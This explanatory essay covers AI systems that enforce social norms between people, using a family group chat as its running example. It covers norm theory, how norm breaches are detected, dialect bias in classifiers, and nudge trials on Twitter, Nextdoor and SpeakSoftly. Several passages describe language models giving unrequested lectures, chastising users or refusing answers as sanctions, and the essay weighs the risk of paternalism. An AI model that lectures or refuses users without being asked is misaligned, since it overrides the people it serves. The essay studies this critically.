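# AI systems that uphold social norms between people: nudges, rebukes and the risk of paternalism

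## Social norms, sanctions and the ways an AI system can intervene

AI systems now take part in interactions that used to involve only people. A messaging app may ask a user to reconsider a harsh message, a chatbot may decline to help someone bully a classmate, and a companion robot may object when one member of a household shouts at another. These are normative interventions, in which an AI system tries to bring someone's conduct towards others into line with a social norm. They range from ones a user hardly notices to ones that come close to public shaming, and people disagree about which of them a machine should perform at all.

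Suppose Ana is angry with her brother and types an insulting message to him in the family's group chat. The chat has an AI assistant that can read the message before anyone else does. Whether and how the assistant should intervene depends on what sort of rule Ana is about to break and on how people ordinarily hold each other to such rules.

### What makes a rule a social norm

"Norm" can mean a law, a custom, a private principle or what most people do. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri imagines a culture in which these conflict. Bribing officials is illegal and many citizens personally condemn it, but people still pay and tolerate bribes. Knowing the law and a citizen's principles would not be enough to predict whether that citizen would pay a bribe.

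Bicchieri's own definition, in the book's opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, turns on what people expect of each other. A rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know that it exists and applies to the situation, and prefer to follow it on condition that they believe two things:

- enough other people in the group follow the rule (an empirical expectation);
- enough other people expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people also need to believe that these others may reward or punish them.

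So Ana prefers to stay civil as long as she thinks the rest of the family stays civil and expects it of her. Bicchieri calls people with such preferences conditional followers. In her notation, a rule R is a social norm for situations of type S in a population P when the subset of conditional followers, P_cf, is large enough. The population follows the norm when a large enough part of P_cf also believes that others follow R and expect them to follow it. A norm can therefore exist while nobody acts on it. Bicchieri's example comes from Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and put them in debt. They were avoiding a norm of reciprocity, and they would not have needed to if the norm had not existed.

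Social norms, on this account, belong to situations in which interests conflict but everyone could gain from restraint. A family quarrel can have that shape. Suppose Ana would most like to insult her brother while he holds back, would next prefer that both hold back, and would least like to hold back while he insults her. That is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does. Bicchieri argues that a norm changes the ranking for people who hold it and whose expectations are met:

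| Outcome | Ana's ranking without the norm | Ana's ranking under the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | second | best |
| Ana insults, her brother holds back | best | third |
| Both insult | third | second |
| Ana holds back, her brother insults | worst | worst |

In the right-hand column, Ana wants to do whatever her brother does. That makes civility stable but fragile, since one insult from him may be enough to return her to the left-hand column. Bicchieri points to experiments with repeated dilemmas of this type, where cooperation starts high and drops steeply once some players defect.

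Several other kinds of rule look like social norms to an observer. Brushing one's teeth is a habit, because people would go on doing it if everyone else stopped. The finger signals of traders on a stock exchange floor are a convention. Their use depends on what others do, but nobody has a motive to cheat, and a trader who ignores them just fails to buy the shares. The rule against killing is a moral rule, because the reason to obey it lies in the rule itself, not in how many others obey, though Bicchieri concedes that even this commitment can weaken where murder happens daily. A law has formal sanctions and can conflict with a social norm. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, describes a road with a posted limit of 65 miles an hour on which drivers treat 75 as the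 proper speed and honk at anyone who obeys the sign.

Which of these categories a rule belongs to depends on the attitude of the people who follow it, so the same rule can be a moral one for Ana and a social norm for her brother. Reminding someone that "people in this family don't talk like that" gives them a reason to be civil if their civility depends on what the others do, but not if they think insults are wrong whatever others do.

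According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Social Norms* (2011), Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood hold that a norm exists when a significant proportion of a group supports a principle and a significant proportion knows of that support. They see the point of norms as accountability, since norms put people in a position to praise and blame each other. Bicchieri, who defines norms through conditional preferences, counts a rule that everyone privately dislikes as a norm if each person believes that the others want it followed. Brennan and his co-authors would not count it, because they require people to actually support the rule.

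Neither theory fits families well. Bicchieri thinks that benevolence mostly guides people among relatives and friends, while norms guide them among strangers. Leibo and colleagues go further and reserve the word "norm" for rules that bind strangers, arguing that relationships within a family depend on its own history and feelings. But Bicchieri's definition allows a population of just a few members, and Leibo and colleagues themselves mention a family in which everyone had to wash their hands on coming home. It seems reasonable to say that Ana's family can have social norms of its own, though a family's norms, such as a rule that siblings trade insults as a form of affection, may differ a good deal from what strangers expect of each other.

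### Sanctions and who imposes them

A sanction is any sign of approval or disapproval that encourages or discourages behaviour, so the term covers praise and frowns as well as penalties. Leibo and colleagues place reminding someone how to behave at the lighter end of the range, and criticism, avoidance, exclusion and physical harm further along. They think a community is probably healthier when it has many steps between the mildest response and the harshest, an idea they take from Elinor Ostrom's work on how groups manage shared resources.

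Sanctions also affect people other than their target. If someone tells friends that a president behaved appallingly, the president will not hear of it or change, but the friends learn what their circle expects of a president. A sanction works only if people recognise it as one. Leibo and colleagues retell the story of the anthropologist Briggs, who lived with Inuit hosts in northern Canada and missed their repeated warnings against public displays of emotion, so they had to give stronger and stronger ones. People could easily miss an AI assistant's sanctions too. Ana might see a small grey notice under her message as a reproach or as more clutter on the screen.

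People respond to the breaking of a norm as well as to the harm it causes. In a study by Mathew and Boyd, Turkana herders in northwest Kenya heard stories about a warrior who contributed nothing to a raid. They were more willing to endorse criticising him, or refusing to lend him an animal, if he was a coward than if he lacked skill. By the same logic, a clumsy message from Ana that accidentally hurts her brother calls for a different response from one she wrote to hurt him.

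Fear of sanctions does not explain all compliance with social norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on social norms notes that people often follow them even in complete anonymity. Bicchieri lists two further motives, the wish to please and the acceptance that what others expect is reasonable. An AI system can therefore intervene without threatening anything. It may be enough to remind Ana of an expectation she already accepts.

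If a woman sends her brother a rude message and he replies "that was out of line", the injured party is enforcing the norm. If a cousin replies instead, that is third-party enforcement, because the cousin neither broke the rule nor suffered from the breach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) reviews the evidence on how common this is, which differs greatly between the laboratory and daily life. In laboratory games, some participants spend their own money to punish people who contributed too little to a common pool, and bystanders will pay to punish a wrong done to someone else. When people record the breaches they meet in daily life, they rarely report direct confrontation, and instead describe gossiping about the offender or avoiding them. Those who do confront an offender tend to be victims themselves or to care about the victim. Even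 in the laboratory, third parties who have the choice prefer rewarding good conduct to punishing bad, and observers think more highly of a bystander who helps the victim than of one who punishes the offender.

Leibo and colleagues describe third-party sanctioning as the normal case, which is consistent with these findings only because they count gossip as a sanction. An AI assistant in a family chat is nearly always a third party, and if it rebukes Ana directly, it does something that human bystanders seldom do. One explanation of why bystanders punish is that they stand to lose something by it, which makes the act a credible sign of their own good character. An AI assistant doesn't risk a ruined dinner or a lost friendship, so its rebuke isn't a sign of this kind and presumably carries less weight.

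### Should machines sanction people?

Leibo and colleagues propose that a behaviour is normative when a "generically conventional pattern of sanctioning" suggests it. A pattern is conventional if people reproduce it mainly because of precedent, and generic if it extends across much of a society. Roughly, insulting people is against a norm because people who do not know each other regularly disapprove of it, and they disapprove because others have done so before.

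Bicchieri's norms consist of beliefs and preferences and may go entirely unenforced, whereas for Leibo and colleagues the pattern of approval and disapproval is what makes the norm, and each new sanction adds to the precedent for the next. On the second view, a machine that chides enough people helps to make the rule it applies. Leibo and colleagues make this point about chatbots, which already pass judgement on people whom users describe to them. If enough users read those judgements, they argue, the general sense of what is proper will shift.

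They go on to ask whether machines, which learn norms from human approval and disapproval, should also sanction humans in turn. An artificial teacher could hardly run a class of small children without doing so. They name four light forms:

- explaining what appropriate language looks like, and so what the norm is;
- chastising, for instance when a user asks how to cheat in an exam or bully a friend;
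- refusing to answer, which at least some users will feel as a sanction whether or not anyone meant it so;
- voting a person's conduct up or down, which need not produce a public score, since the system could show the vote to that user alone and store nothing.

Leibo and colleagues observe that language models already do much of this when they push back against requests, challenge premises and give users unrequested lectures. Still, they are uneasy about the prospect. A government could pass a law obliging every chatbot to sanction impolite speech, which they call "relatively dystopian" for a liberal democracy. This possibility raises the question of who may choose the norms.

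Doing nothing also carries a risk. Leibo and colleagues argue that if a user feeds extremist jokes to a companion chatbot and it does not object, the user may conclude that people tolerate such jokes. If the chatbot joins in, the user may conclude that they are normal. They therefore suggest that companion systems should be willing to sanction users lightly, for example by pointing out that certain words may hurt others. It is less clear how far this applies to Ana, who is writing to her brother. She could infer little from the silence of an assistant that never comments on anyone's messages, but a good deal if it usually comments on insults and lets this one pass.

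### What the assistant can do about Ana's message

Many interventions milder than a sanction are nudges, which shift behaviour by changing how a choice is presented, without removing options or adding significant costs. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) gives the standard example of an employer who enrols staff in a pension plan by default and lets them opt out. Other examples are warning labels on tobacco and official messages that try to get people to obey the law by telling them that others already do. These messages work directly on what Bicchieri calls empirical expectations.

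Koralus points out that even a gentle default takes some effort to escape, since employees in the pension case who never look at the paperwork can regain their full choice only by spending time on the form. Koralus also cites a 2022 analysis that found no evidence that nudges work in general after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print the studies that worked. Any claim that a prompt in a family chat works therefore needs its own evidence.

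From mildest to strongest, the assistant has roughly these options:

1. Stay silent. The message goes out as Ana typed it.
2. Ask her to reconsider. A line appears before sending: "This might hurt him. Send anyway?"
3. Offer other wording, such as "I'm angry that you left all this to me again."
4. Rebuke her, by telling her that it is wrong to speak to her brother like that.
5. Refuse to help. This arises only if Ana has asked for something, say a crueller version of the insult.
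6. Tell others: her brother, their parents, or moderators at the company that runs the chat.

The prompt and the suggested wording are nudges as long as Ana can dismiss them with a tap. The rebuke is a sanction, and Ana may take the refusal as one too. The order is only approximate, because a rebuke that the whole family can read may hurt more than a private refusal. Telling others is at the top of the list, even though gossip is what people do most readily, because the assistant would be passing on a draft that Ana might have deleted, while a gossiping cousin passes on something she said.

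Four questions distinguish the cases better than the list does: who asked for the intervention, whom it benefits, whether it is visible, and how serious the consequences of ignoring it are.

Suppose Ana, after a quarrel, switched on a setting that interrupts her with a prompt when she writes in anger. She has asked for the prompt, much as she might have a friend promise to take her phone away. If her parents had switched the setting on for everyone, or the company had done so by default, Ana would read the same words, but someone else would have decided that she should see them.

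An intervention can benefit several people. Stopping Ana spares her brother the insult and gives the rest of the family a quieter evening. It may also spare her a week of regret, and perhaps the company keeps a customer. Most interventions in a quarrel serve somebody besides the person being steered, whereas a pension default mainly serves that person. Paternalism usually means interfering with someone for their own good, so stopping Ana for her brother's sake needs a different defence and is open to different objections.

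Ana can argue with a prompt on the screen or turn it off. The assistant could also soften her message to her brother, or delay it for an hour, without telling her. She cannot object to a change she does not know about, and if the message is softened, her brother reads words she never wrote. If the rest of the family can see a prompt, what would have been a private reminder becomes an embarrassment.

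The consequences of ignoring an intervention range from a single extra tap, to a ten-minute delay or losing the assistant's help, to Ana's parents knowing what she nearly said. Design details can make these consequences much more or less severe. If the chat showed everyone a small label reading "sent despite a warning", Ana could still dismiss the prompt with one tap, but her mother would see that she had ignored it.

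## Recognising a breach of a norm, and the errors that follow

The assistant in the family chat has to classify Ana's message as a breach of a norm before it can question it. Two related projects from 2024, both based mainly at Monash University in Australia, broke that classification into steps. The models they used are long out of date, but the steps still describe the task well.

### From a message to a verdict

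Zhan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RENOVI*, assembled a benchmark, meaning a standard set of test cases, from 9,258 conversations that follow or break Chinese social norms. People wrote 512 of them and ChatGPT generated the rest. Hua, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SADAS*, built an assistant that applies the same steps to live speech. Suppose Ana has typed "You never lift a finger, you parasite". The steps are:

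1. Classify the norm. The researchers distinguish seven categories, among them requests, thanks and criticism. Ana's message is a criticism.
2. Judge whether the message follows the norm or violates it.
3. Estimate the impact, which is high if the message is likely to upset the other person or damage the relationship, and low otherwise.
4. Generate a remedy, usually a politer version of the same message.
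5. Justify the remedy, by stating the rule and explaining why the new wording respects it.

SADAS is for two people who share neither a language nor a culture. The speaker wears a headset with a display, and the system transcribes and translates each sentence and checks it for breaches of norms. If it rates a breach as low impact, it sends a politer version straight to the listener. If it rates the breach as high impact, it shows the speaker the plain translation, the politer version and the justification, and the speaker picks what to send. The impact rating therefore determines whether the speaker gets to choose. If the system mistook a serious insult for a minor one, the listener would hear a politer version that the speaker had not chosen.

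The best version of SADAS found 68% of the breaches in its test conversations, and 81% of its flags were right. GPT-3.5 on its own did far worse. Current models would presumably beat these figures easily, but people disagree about what counts as a breach, and a better model can't fix that. When inspectors rechecked 1,012 of the RENOVI conversations, 28% contained disputed labels, which the chief annotator had to settle. Agreement measured by kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.68 on whether a message broke the norm and 0.59 on how serious the breach was. Even people who knew Chinese culture and could read the whole conversation disagreed, so in such cases some people will think a detector is wrong whatever it decides.

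Hua and colleagues trained SADAS on Chinese conversations but maintained that the norms in them apply across languages and cultures. That is a strong assumption, and it points to two kinds of error. If the assistant flags "parasite", it may have missed that Ana was teasing. Or it may have correctly read her as rude but applied a rule that her family does not have, because siblings in it are allowed to call each other anything. Seeing more of the conversation would help with the first error but less with the second, because the assistant would need to know what these particular people expect of each other.

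### Predicting what people find appropriate

Language models are very good at estimating what the average American finds appropriate. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 555 scenarios that combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. 555 Americans had rated the scenarios from 0 to 9, with about 40 ratings for each, and the models had to estimate the average rating. GPT-4.5 was off by 0.68 points on average, which was closer than any of the participants came with their own ratings. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each beat at least 96% of participants.

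The comparison favours the models somewhat, because the participants gave their own opinion and the models had to guess the average. But in a follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) compared six models with estimates from 320 people, and the models still clearly beat the average person. Averaging people's answers cancelled out many of their mistakes, which varied from person to person. The models' mistakes were alike, so a second model adds little as a check on the first. For instance, all four models in the earlier test rated mumbling at the movies as much less acceptable than people did. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the models picked up mumbling's generally bad reputation and missed that it is the considerate way to talk in a cinema.

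Models are much less accurate when asked how norms differ between societies. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, published in 2025 as *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating of 150 scenarios. All four models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their real size. They also ranked the societies poorly. For a typical scenario, the correlation between a model's estimates and the survey was only 0.23 to 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match. The models did worse on ordinary behaviour such as talking than on kissing and flirting, which matters for an assistant that reads messages.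 Asking in the local language helped a little. When the researchers named no society, the models' answers were close to their estimates for the United States.

One weakness of the survey is that 70% of respondents in the average society were students. But Eriksson and colleagues found nearly the same averages among students alone, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its estimates.

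A national average is a poor guide to one family's norms. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) report in *Whose Norms?* that people within a single country disagree about norms, so no single national label fits. Ana's family may also have rules that no survey covers. An assistant that doesn't know the family has to work out whether a rule applies there, and models are worse at this than at judging whether someone kept a rule the models have been given.

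In *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) tested two abilities separately in seven models: recognising whether a norm bears on an action, and judging whether the action complies with it. They used NormAd, an existing benchmark of 2,615 short stories about etiquette from 75 countries. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| What the model received | Does the norm apply? | Does the action comply? |
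|---|---|---|
| The specific rule | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| A country and an abstract value | 0.24 | not given here |
| A country only | 0.05 | 0.53 |

The seven models' compliance scores for the middle row average 0.68, so their ability to judge compliance declines gradually as information is removed, while their ability to tell whether a norm applies drops sharply. The lowest score is partly a product of the test, because a model that sees only a country's name never sees the rule it has to judge, but an assistant in a family chat is in much the same position because families rarely write their rules down. Given only the country's name, the two strongest models, from OpenAI and Google, scored just 0.11 and 0.15. The five small models also confused whether a rule applied with whether the action complied with it. Even when shown the rule, they were on average 38 percentage points more likely to call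 it irrelevant when the action broke it than when the action complied.

A newer approach handles open conversation and chooses the relevant norms in a separate step. In *Cultural Compass*, Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) sort norms by where they apply, what they govern and what makes people comply. They also separate norms between people from norms between a person and an AI system. For each norm they generate 40 prompts and collect a chatbot's replies. One language model then picks out the norms relevant to each prompt, and a second checks whether the reply violates them.

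Their pipeline tests what chatbots write, so it shows only indirectly how well a system would judge Ana. The chatbots sometimes violated norms between people, for example by encouraging a user to break one. When the prompts named no country, Gemini 2 Flash did this in 22% of cases, GPT-4o in 15% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 4%. Rates were lower for Western countries such as the United States than for China or South Korea. Cheng and colleagues had not yet checked the judging models against human experts, so some of these violations may be errors by those models.

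### What the words leave out

The other kind of error is to misread what someone said, most obviously when they are teasing. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "You're a fool", which white Americans may take as an insult but which often signals play among African Americans. Friends and siblings everywhere have phrases like this, which outsiders also misread.

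Sometimes whether a message is harmful depends on who sent it. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, imagine a 13-year-old who receives the message "don't tell your mum about our chats". The message is a warning sign of grooming if it comes from an unknown adult but harmless if it comes from an older sibling planning a surprise present, and nothing in the wording distinguishes the two cases.

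Private history can also make polite words cruel. If Ana writes "Say hi to Laura from me" to her brother, and Laura left him last week, a detector without that information will let the message through. Detectors can miss irony too, because a sarcastic "Great job, as always" contains only praise.

A justified angry reply is even harder to classify. Suppose Ana's brother borrowed money from their mother and lied about it, and Ana writes to him, "You lied to her. You should be ashamed". She is sanctioning him for breaking a norm, but the sanction looks a lot like an insult. She may also feel that she no longer owes him civility because he insulted her on the phone an hour ago, and that call is not in the chat. A detector that reacts to harsh words will tend to flag the person who objects to bad behaviour as well as the person who behaved badly.

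There is some evidence that AI systems confuse a reply to an attack with the attack itself. Sabadin and colleagues tested several screening systems on sentences that included counter-speech, in which someone quotes or mentions a hateful remark to oppose it. A small model from 2025, built to screen requests to chatbots, flagged about 65% of the counter-speech. The same confusion applies to a family quarrel, although hate speech is more extreme and the model was working outside its intended use.

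More context would prevent some of these mistakes. SADAS estimated the impact of a sentence from that sentence and the two before it, while a current model could process years of family messages. But as Sabadin and colleagues point out, a system that needs more context exposes more ordinary private speech to analysis. Even a complete archive of the chat would leave out phone calls, facial expressions and anything that happened in person.

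### Why most flags can be wrong

When breaches are rare, most of the flags raised by even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong. Suppose a family sends 1,000 messages, and 20 of them (2%) break one of its norms. The assistant correctly flags 18 of the 20 breaches (90%), but it also flags 49 of the 980 innocent messages (5%). Only 18 of its 67 flags, or about 27%, are right.

In general, if p is the share of messages that are breaches, c the share of breaches the detector catches and f the share of innocent messages it flags, then

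share of flags that are right = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × f).

The same invented detector does much better where breaches are common:

| Breaches per 1,000 messages | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 140 | 126 | 43 | 75% |
| 300 | 270 | 35 | 89% |

The middle row is close to the rate in the human-written RENOVI conversations, where 1,076 of 7,830 utterances violated a norm. The writers were told to work social norms into their dialogues, so ordinary family conversations presumably contain fewer violations. A detector that does well on such a benchmark may therefore do worse in daily use.

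One remedy is to flag fewer innocent messages. In the first row, the assistant would have to cut its false flags from 5% of innocent messages to about 1.8% for half its flags to be right. Cutting false flags usually means missing more real breaches. Of two screening models that Sabadin and colleagues tested in English, one missed under 1% of veiled hate but flagged 61% of harmless sentences that resembled hate, while the other missed 9% and flagged 26%.

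Another remedy is to check messages only when breaches are likely. If Ana switches the assistant on during quarrels, when perhaps a third of her messages breach a norm, most of its flags will be right. An assistant that checks every message all year will mostly interrupt people who have done nothing wrong. False flags matter more when they lead to a rebuke, which accuses Ana of something, than when they lead to a prompt she can dismiss with a tap.

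### Whose messages the detectors misread

Some people's innocent messages run a higher risk than others', although the example assumed equal risk. As Sabadin and colleagues recount, Sap and co-authors showed in 2019 that classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech data were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Part of the problem came from the people who labelled the data, who were less inclined to call a tweet offensive when they learned its likely dialect. In 2021 Dias Oliva and co-authors ran a popular toxicity-scoring service on tweets by prominent American drag queens and found that many of their accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens use mock insults among themselves partly to practise coping with hostility, and the service scored these insults as hostile.

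Recent language models still show the problem with African American English. For *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 20 messages in both standard American English and African American English, keeping the content the same, and had 19 models label them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. All 19 labelled the African American English versions angry more often, by 15 percentage points on average, and 18 labelled them toxic more often, by 9 points on average. Twenty pairs is a small set, and the difference in anger was statistically significant for only nine of the models individually. Still, models from nine organisations seem unlikely to err in the same direction by accident.

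Dorn and colleagues reached a similar result with real tweets. They had 875 tweets labelled for emotion. For those that used African American English heavily, they relied only on African American annotators who speak the dialect. Among tweets without anger, SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected it in 25% of those in general American English and 60% of those in African American English. The models, like the annotators from outside the community, gave more weight to profanity than the community's annotators did. However, only three annotators came from the community, and the tweets date from 2010 to 2014.

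The newer evidence on drag queens is more limited. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a collection of queer slang, includes drag expressions such as "throw shade". Two older classifiers marked 8% and 31% of its examples as toxic, although every example was harmless. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight systems based on language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, on 300 posts containing slurs that the targeted groups have partly reclaimed for friendly use. The systems agreed poorly with annotators from those groups, with kappas between −0.10 and 0.30, and agreed least on the slur reclaimed in Black communities. These models are no longer current, so newer ones may do better.

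Explaining the difference between friendly and hateful uses of reclaimed language to a system does not reliably correct its errors. When Chance and Chang told one moderation model, ShieldGemma, that reclaimed language breaks no rule, its scores fell for both friendly and hateful uses. The model had become more lenient overall, which spares some innocent people but leaves others with less protection.

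Most errors with dialect are misreadings, in which a system takes ordinary speech for anger. Reclaimed slurs can involve both kinds of error, because a system may mistake a greeting for an attack, or recognise the greeting and still apply a ban that the speakers do not share. Either way, the inequality is worse when breaches are rare. If the invented assistant flagged 10% of one family's innocent messages instead of 5%, and everything else stayed the same, it would raise 98 false flags and 18 correct ones. Only about 16% of the family's flags would be right, and its members would have good reason to stop reading them.

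## Nudges: prompts to reconsider and suggested wording

Ana can dismiss a mistaken prompt with one tap, but a prompt that is so easy to ignore may also achieve nothing. A prompt can give Ana time to calm down, change what she believes about how other people behave and what they expect, or suggest better wording, and each of these can fail for different reasons.

### Three ways a prompt can work

The simplest mechanism is delay, because people write things in anger that they would not write an hour later. A 2011 study of regretted Facebook posts found that many people had posted while venting frustration or in a highly emotional state. A pause helps them only if they use it to reconsider. *SpeakSoftly* (Chan, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a study of couples who argue by text, borrows the psychologist James Gross's distinction between reappraisal, which is coming to see a situation differently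 before the emotion has fully formed, and suppression, which is hiding an emotion while still feeling it. If a pause only stops someone from typing an insult, they may stay just as angry and say it on the phone instead. Delay also doesn't help when people mean what they wrote.

A prompt can also work through Ana's expectations about what others do or approve of. Bicchieri and Dimant (2019), in *Nudging with Care*, call this a norm nudge. American households that received letters comparing their electricity use with their neighbours' cut their use by as much as a price rise of 11 to 20% would have. The equivalent in the family chat might be "Nobody else here has sent an insult this month".

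Norm nudges can backfire, because people draw unintended conclusions from them. In another study of electricity use, households that learned they were using less than average began to use more. Adding a smiling face to their letters to show approval prevented this. Publicising bad behaviour can make it look normal, so a notice that a third of the messages in the chat contain insults might encourage Ana to send another. Bicchieri and Dimant see a similar problem with using "should" on its own. Telling teachers in India that they should come to work suggests that most of them stay away, although about 75% turn up on a given day. "Please be kind to your family" could likewise suggest to Ana that people in the chat usually aren't kind.

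People also interpret vague information in ways that suit them. In one experiment that Bicchieri and Dimant describe, participants had to guess whether most earlier participants had lied about the result of a die roll. Of those who knew they would soon have the chance to lie themselves, 63% guessed that most had lied, compared with 47% of those who did not yet know they would roll a die. Participants did not distort their beliefs about what others approve of in this way, perhaps because it is harder to pretend that people approve of lying than that they lie.

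People can explain the information away even more easily when they aren't told which group it describes. In a game about sharing money, some players learned that most people in their position had given back at least half. When giving back half was expensive and there was a small fine for not doing so, these players gave back less. Bicchieri and Dimant think the players told themselves that the figure came from people for whom sharing had been cheap. British doctors found it harder to explain the figure away when they learned that they prescribed more antibiotics than 80% of practices in their own area, and they cut back.

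If Ana is angry, she has a strong motive to believe that her whole family talks like this, or that what "most people" do applies only to people with nicer brothers. In *Norm nudging and twisting preferences*, Bicchieri (2023) advises policymakers to find out how a message will change people's expectations before sending it. That is hard for an assistant that has no information about the family's norms.

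The remaining mechanism is ready-made wording. Ana may want to be civil but not know how to express her anger without insults, and she is least able to work it out while she is furious. Several systems base their suggestions on nonviolent communication, a method that the psychologist Marshall Rosenberg developed. Its four steps are an observation without judgement, a feeling, the need behind the feeling, and a specific request. Ana's "You never lift a finger, you parasite" might become "I've taken Mum to the hospital four times this month. I'm worn out and angry, and I need to share this with someone. Can you drive her on Thursday?"

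Most real prompts combine these mechanisms. Even a neutral question such as "Do you want to review this?" causes a delay and hints that somebody might object.

### Prompts on Twitter and filters on Nextdoor

By 2021 Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and several other platforms were asking users to reconsider hurtful comments, but none had published detailed results. Twitter then ran a six-week experiment, described in *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021). The prompt appeared when someone tried to post a reply in English that Twitter's classifier scored as offensive. It showed the draft again, with buttons to send, edit or delete it. Each user saw at most two prompts a day. Few of the classifier's flags were wrong. Groups of five people judged a sample of the replies that qualified for a prompt, and in 95% of cases the majority called the reply toxic.

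The experiment included 219,052 users. When a user first wrote a qualifying reply, Twitter randomly assigned them either to see prompts from then on or never to see one. People sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. In a sample of 100 revised replies, 37 had become less offensive and 3 more offensive. The other 60 were as offensive as before, mostly because the user had made only trivial changes or had put asterisks in a swear word. So about one prompt in six led someone to drop or soften a reply.

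Over the whole experiment, users in the prompted group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group, an average of 5.80 each compared with 6.20. They did not post less overall. Some of the difference came from replies they never drafted, as 4.3% fewer people in the prompted group wrote a second qualifying reply and 12.9% fewer wrote five or more. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that about three quarters of the drop came from replies that people cancelled or cleaned up after a prompt, and a quarter from later replies they did not write.

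It is less clear why people wrote fewer offensive replies later. They may have learned that others object to insults, or just wanted to avoid the interruption. Some may have learned to get past the classifier, which both triggered the prompts and measured the results. If it failed to recognise swear words with asterisks in them, a user who switched to asterisks would have seemed to write fewer offensive replies. However, other people's answers to the prompted replies were also slightly less likely to be offensive (2.9%, compared with 3.1% in the control group), and evasion by the prompted users is a less obvious explanation for that.

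The study found little sign that prompts saved people from regret. Katsaros and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter at the time, had expected prompted users to delete fewer of their tweets, but the number of deletions did not change. This is weak evidence, because people delete tweets for many reasons. The prompts also lost some of their effect with repetition. Users cancelled 11% of their replies at the first prompt and a smaller share at each later one, and the share fell for both frequent and occasional offenders. If Ana's assistant prompts her every evening, she will probably stop reading the prompts.

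Katsaros and colleagues concede that they don't know how the prompts felt to users. Someone replying to an attack might have seen the prompt as an obstacle to defending themselves.

A platform can also hide offensive messages from readers instead of asking the people who wrote them to reconsider. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials, each with 100,000 users, on Nextdoor, a network on which neighbours use their real names. In the first, from 2022, the filter hid a comment only after a member had reported it. By then many people had already read it, so views of offensive comments fell by only 12%. In the second, which began in November 2023, software scored posts and comments almost as soon as people wrote them and hid the worst from the newsfeed. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%. Neither filter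 significantly changed how often people visited the site, how much they read or posted, or how much offensive content they wrote.

Grüning and Katsaros suggest that the filters changed nothing because nobody knew about them. Someone whose post is hidden doesn't learn that anyone objected, whereas a prompt reaches the writer directly. They cite an earlier study of Facebook, in which people wrote fewer rule-breaking comments after the company removed one of their comments and told them, but not after it hid one without telling them.

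The explanation is plausible, but the Nextdoor trials did not compare a filter with a prompt, and offensive content was rare on the site. In the second trial, users without the filter saw about one offensive post in every 1,700 post views, so even a filter that hid nearly all of them changed little of what people read. Users also wrote so few offensive comments that the trial could not have detected a 6% drop like the one Twitter found. Twitter's trial, by contrast, enrolled only people who had just written something offensive. The Nextdoor trials are therefore good evidence that a filter does not drive people away or lead them to talk more, but much weaker evidence about its effect on people who write offensive comments.

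A silent filter would also do more damage in a family than among neighbours. If the assistant hid Ana's message from her brother, she might take his silence for contempt.

### SpeakSoftly: prompts between partners

A quarrelling couple is closer to Ana's situation than strangers on Twitter are. Chan and colleagues built SpeakSoftly, a chat app that uses a language model to check every message for verbal aggression, which the designers define as personal judgements, labels, commands and accusations. If the model finds any, the app holds the message back and shows the sender a pop-up. The sender can revise the message or press "skip" to send it unchanged. The partner never sees the pop-up, because the designers feared that a visible mediator would become a referee and give the couple something else to fight over.

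The researchers recruited couples who often argued aggressively by text. In the simulated phase, 31 people discussed real disagreements of medium intensity with their partners in sessions of up to 16 minutes. They completed a baseline session without intervention and one session in each of three modes. The researchers varied the order of the modes. After each session, participants rated on seven-point scales how they had communicated, how well they had understood themselves and their partner, and whether the relationship had benefited. The table gives the median ratings.

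| Condition | What the sender received | Communication | Understanding | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | nothing | 5.00 | 5.17 | 5.00 |
| Basic Reminder | the words "Verbal aggression detected" | 5.29 | 5.50 | 5.00 |
| Neutral Guide | suggested wording in a matter-of-fact tone and, on request, an analysis of both partners' feelings and needs | 5.71* | 5.83 | 5.67* |
| Empathetic Guide | the same help in a warm tone, with thumbs-up signs and points for revising a message | 5.71* | 6.00* | 5.67* |

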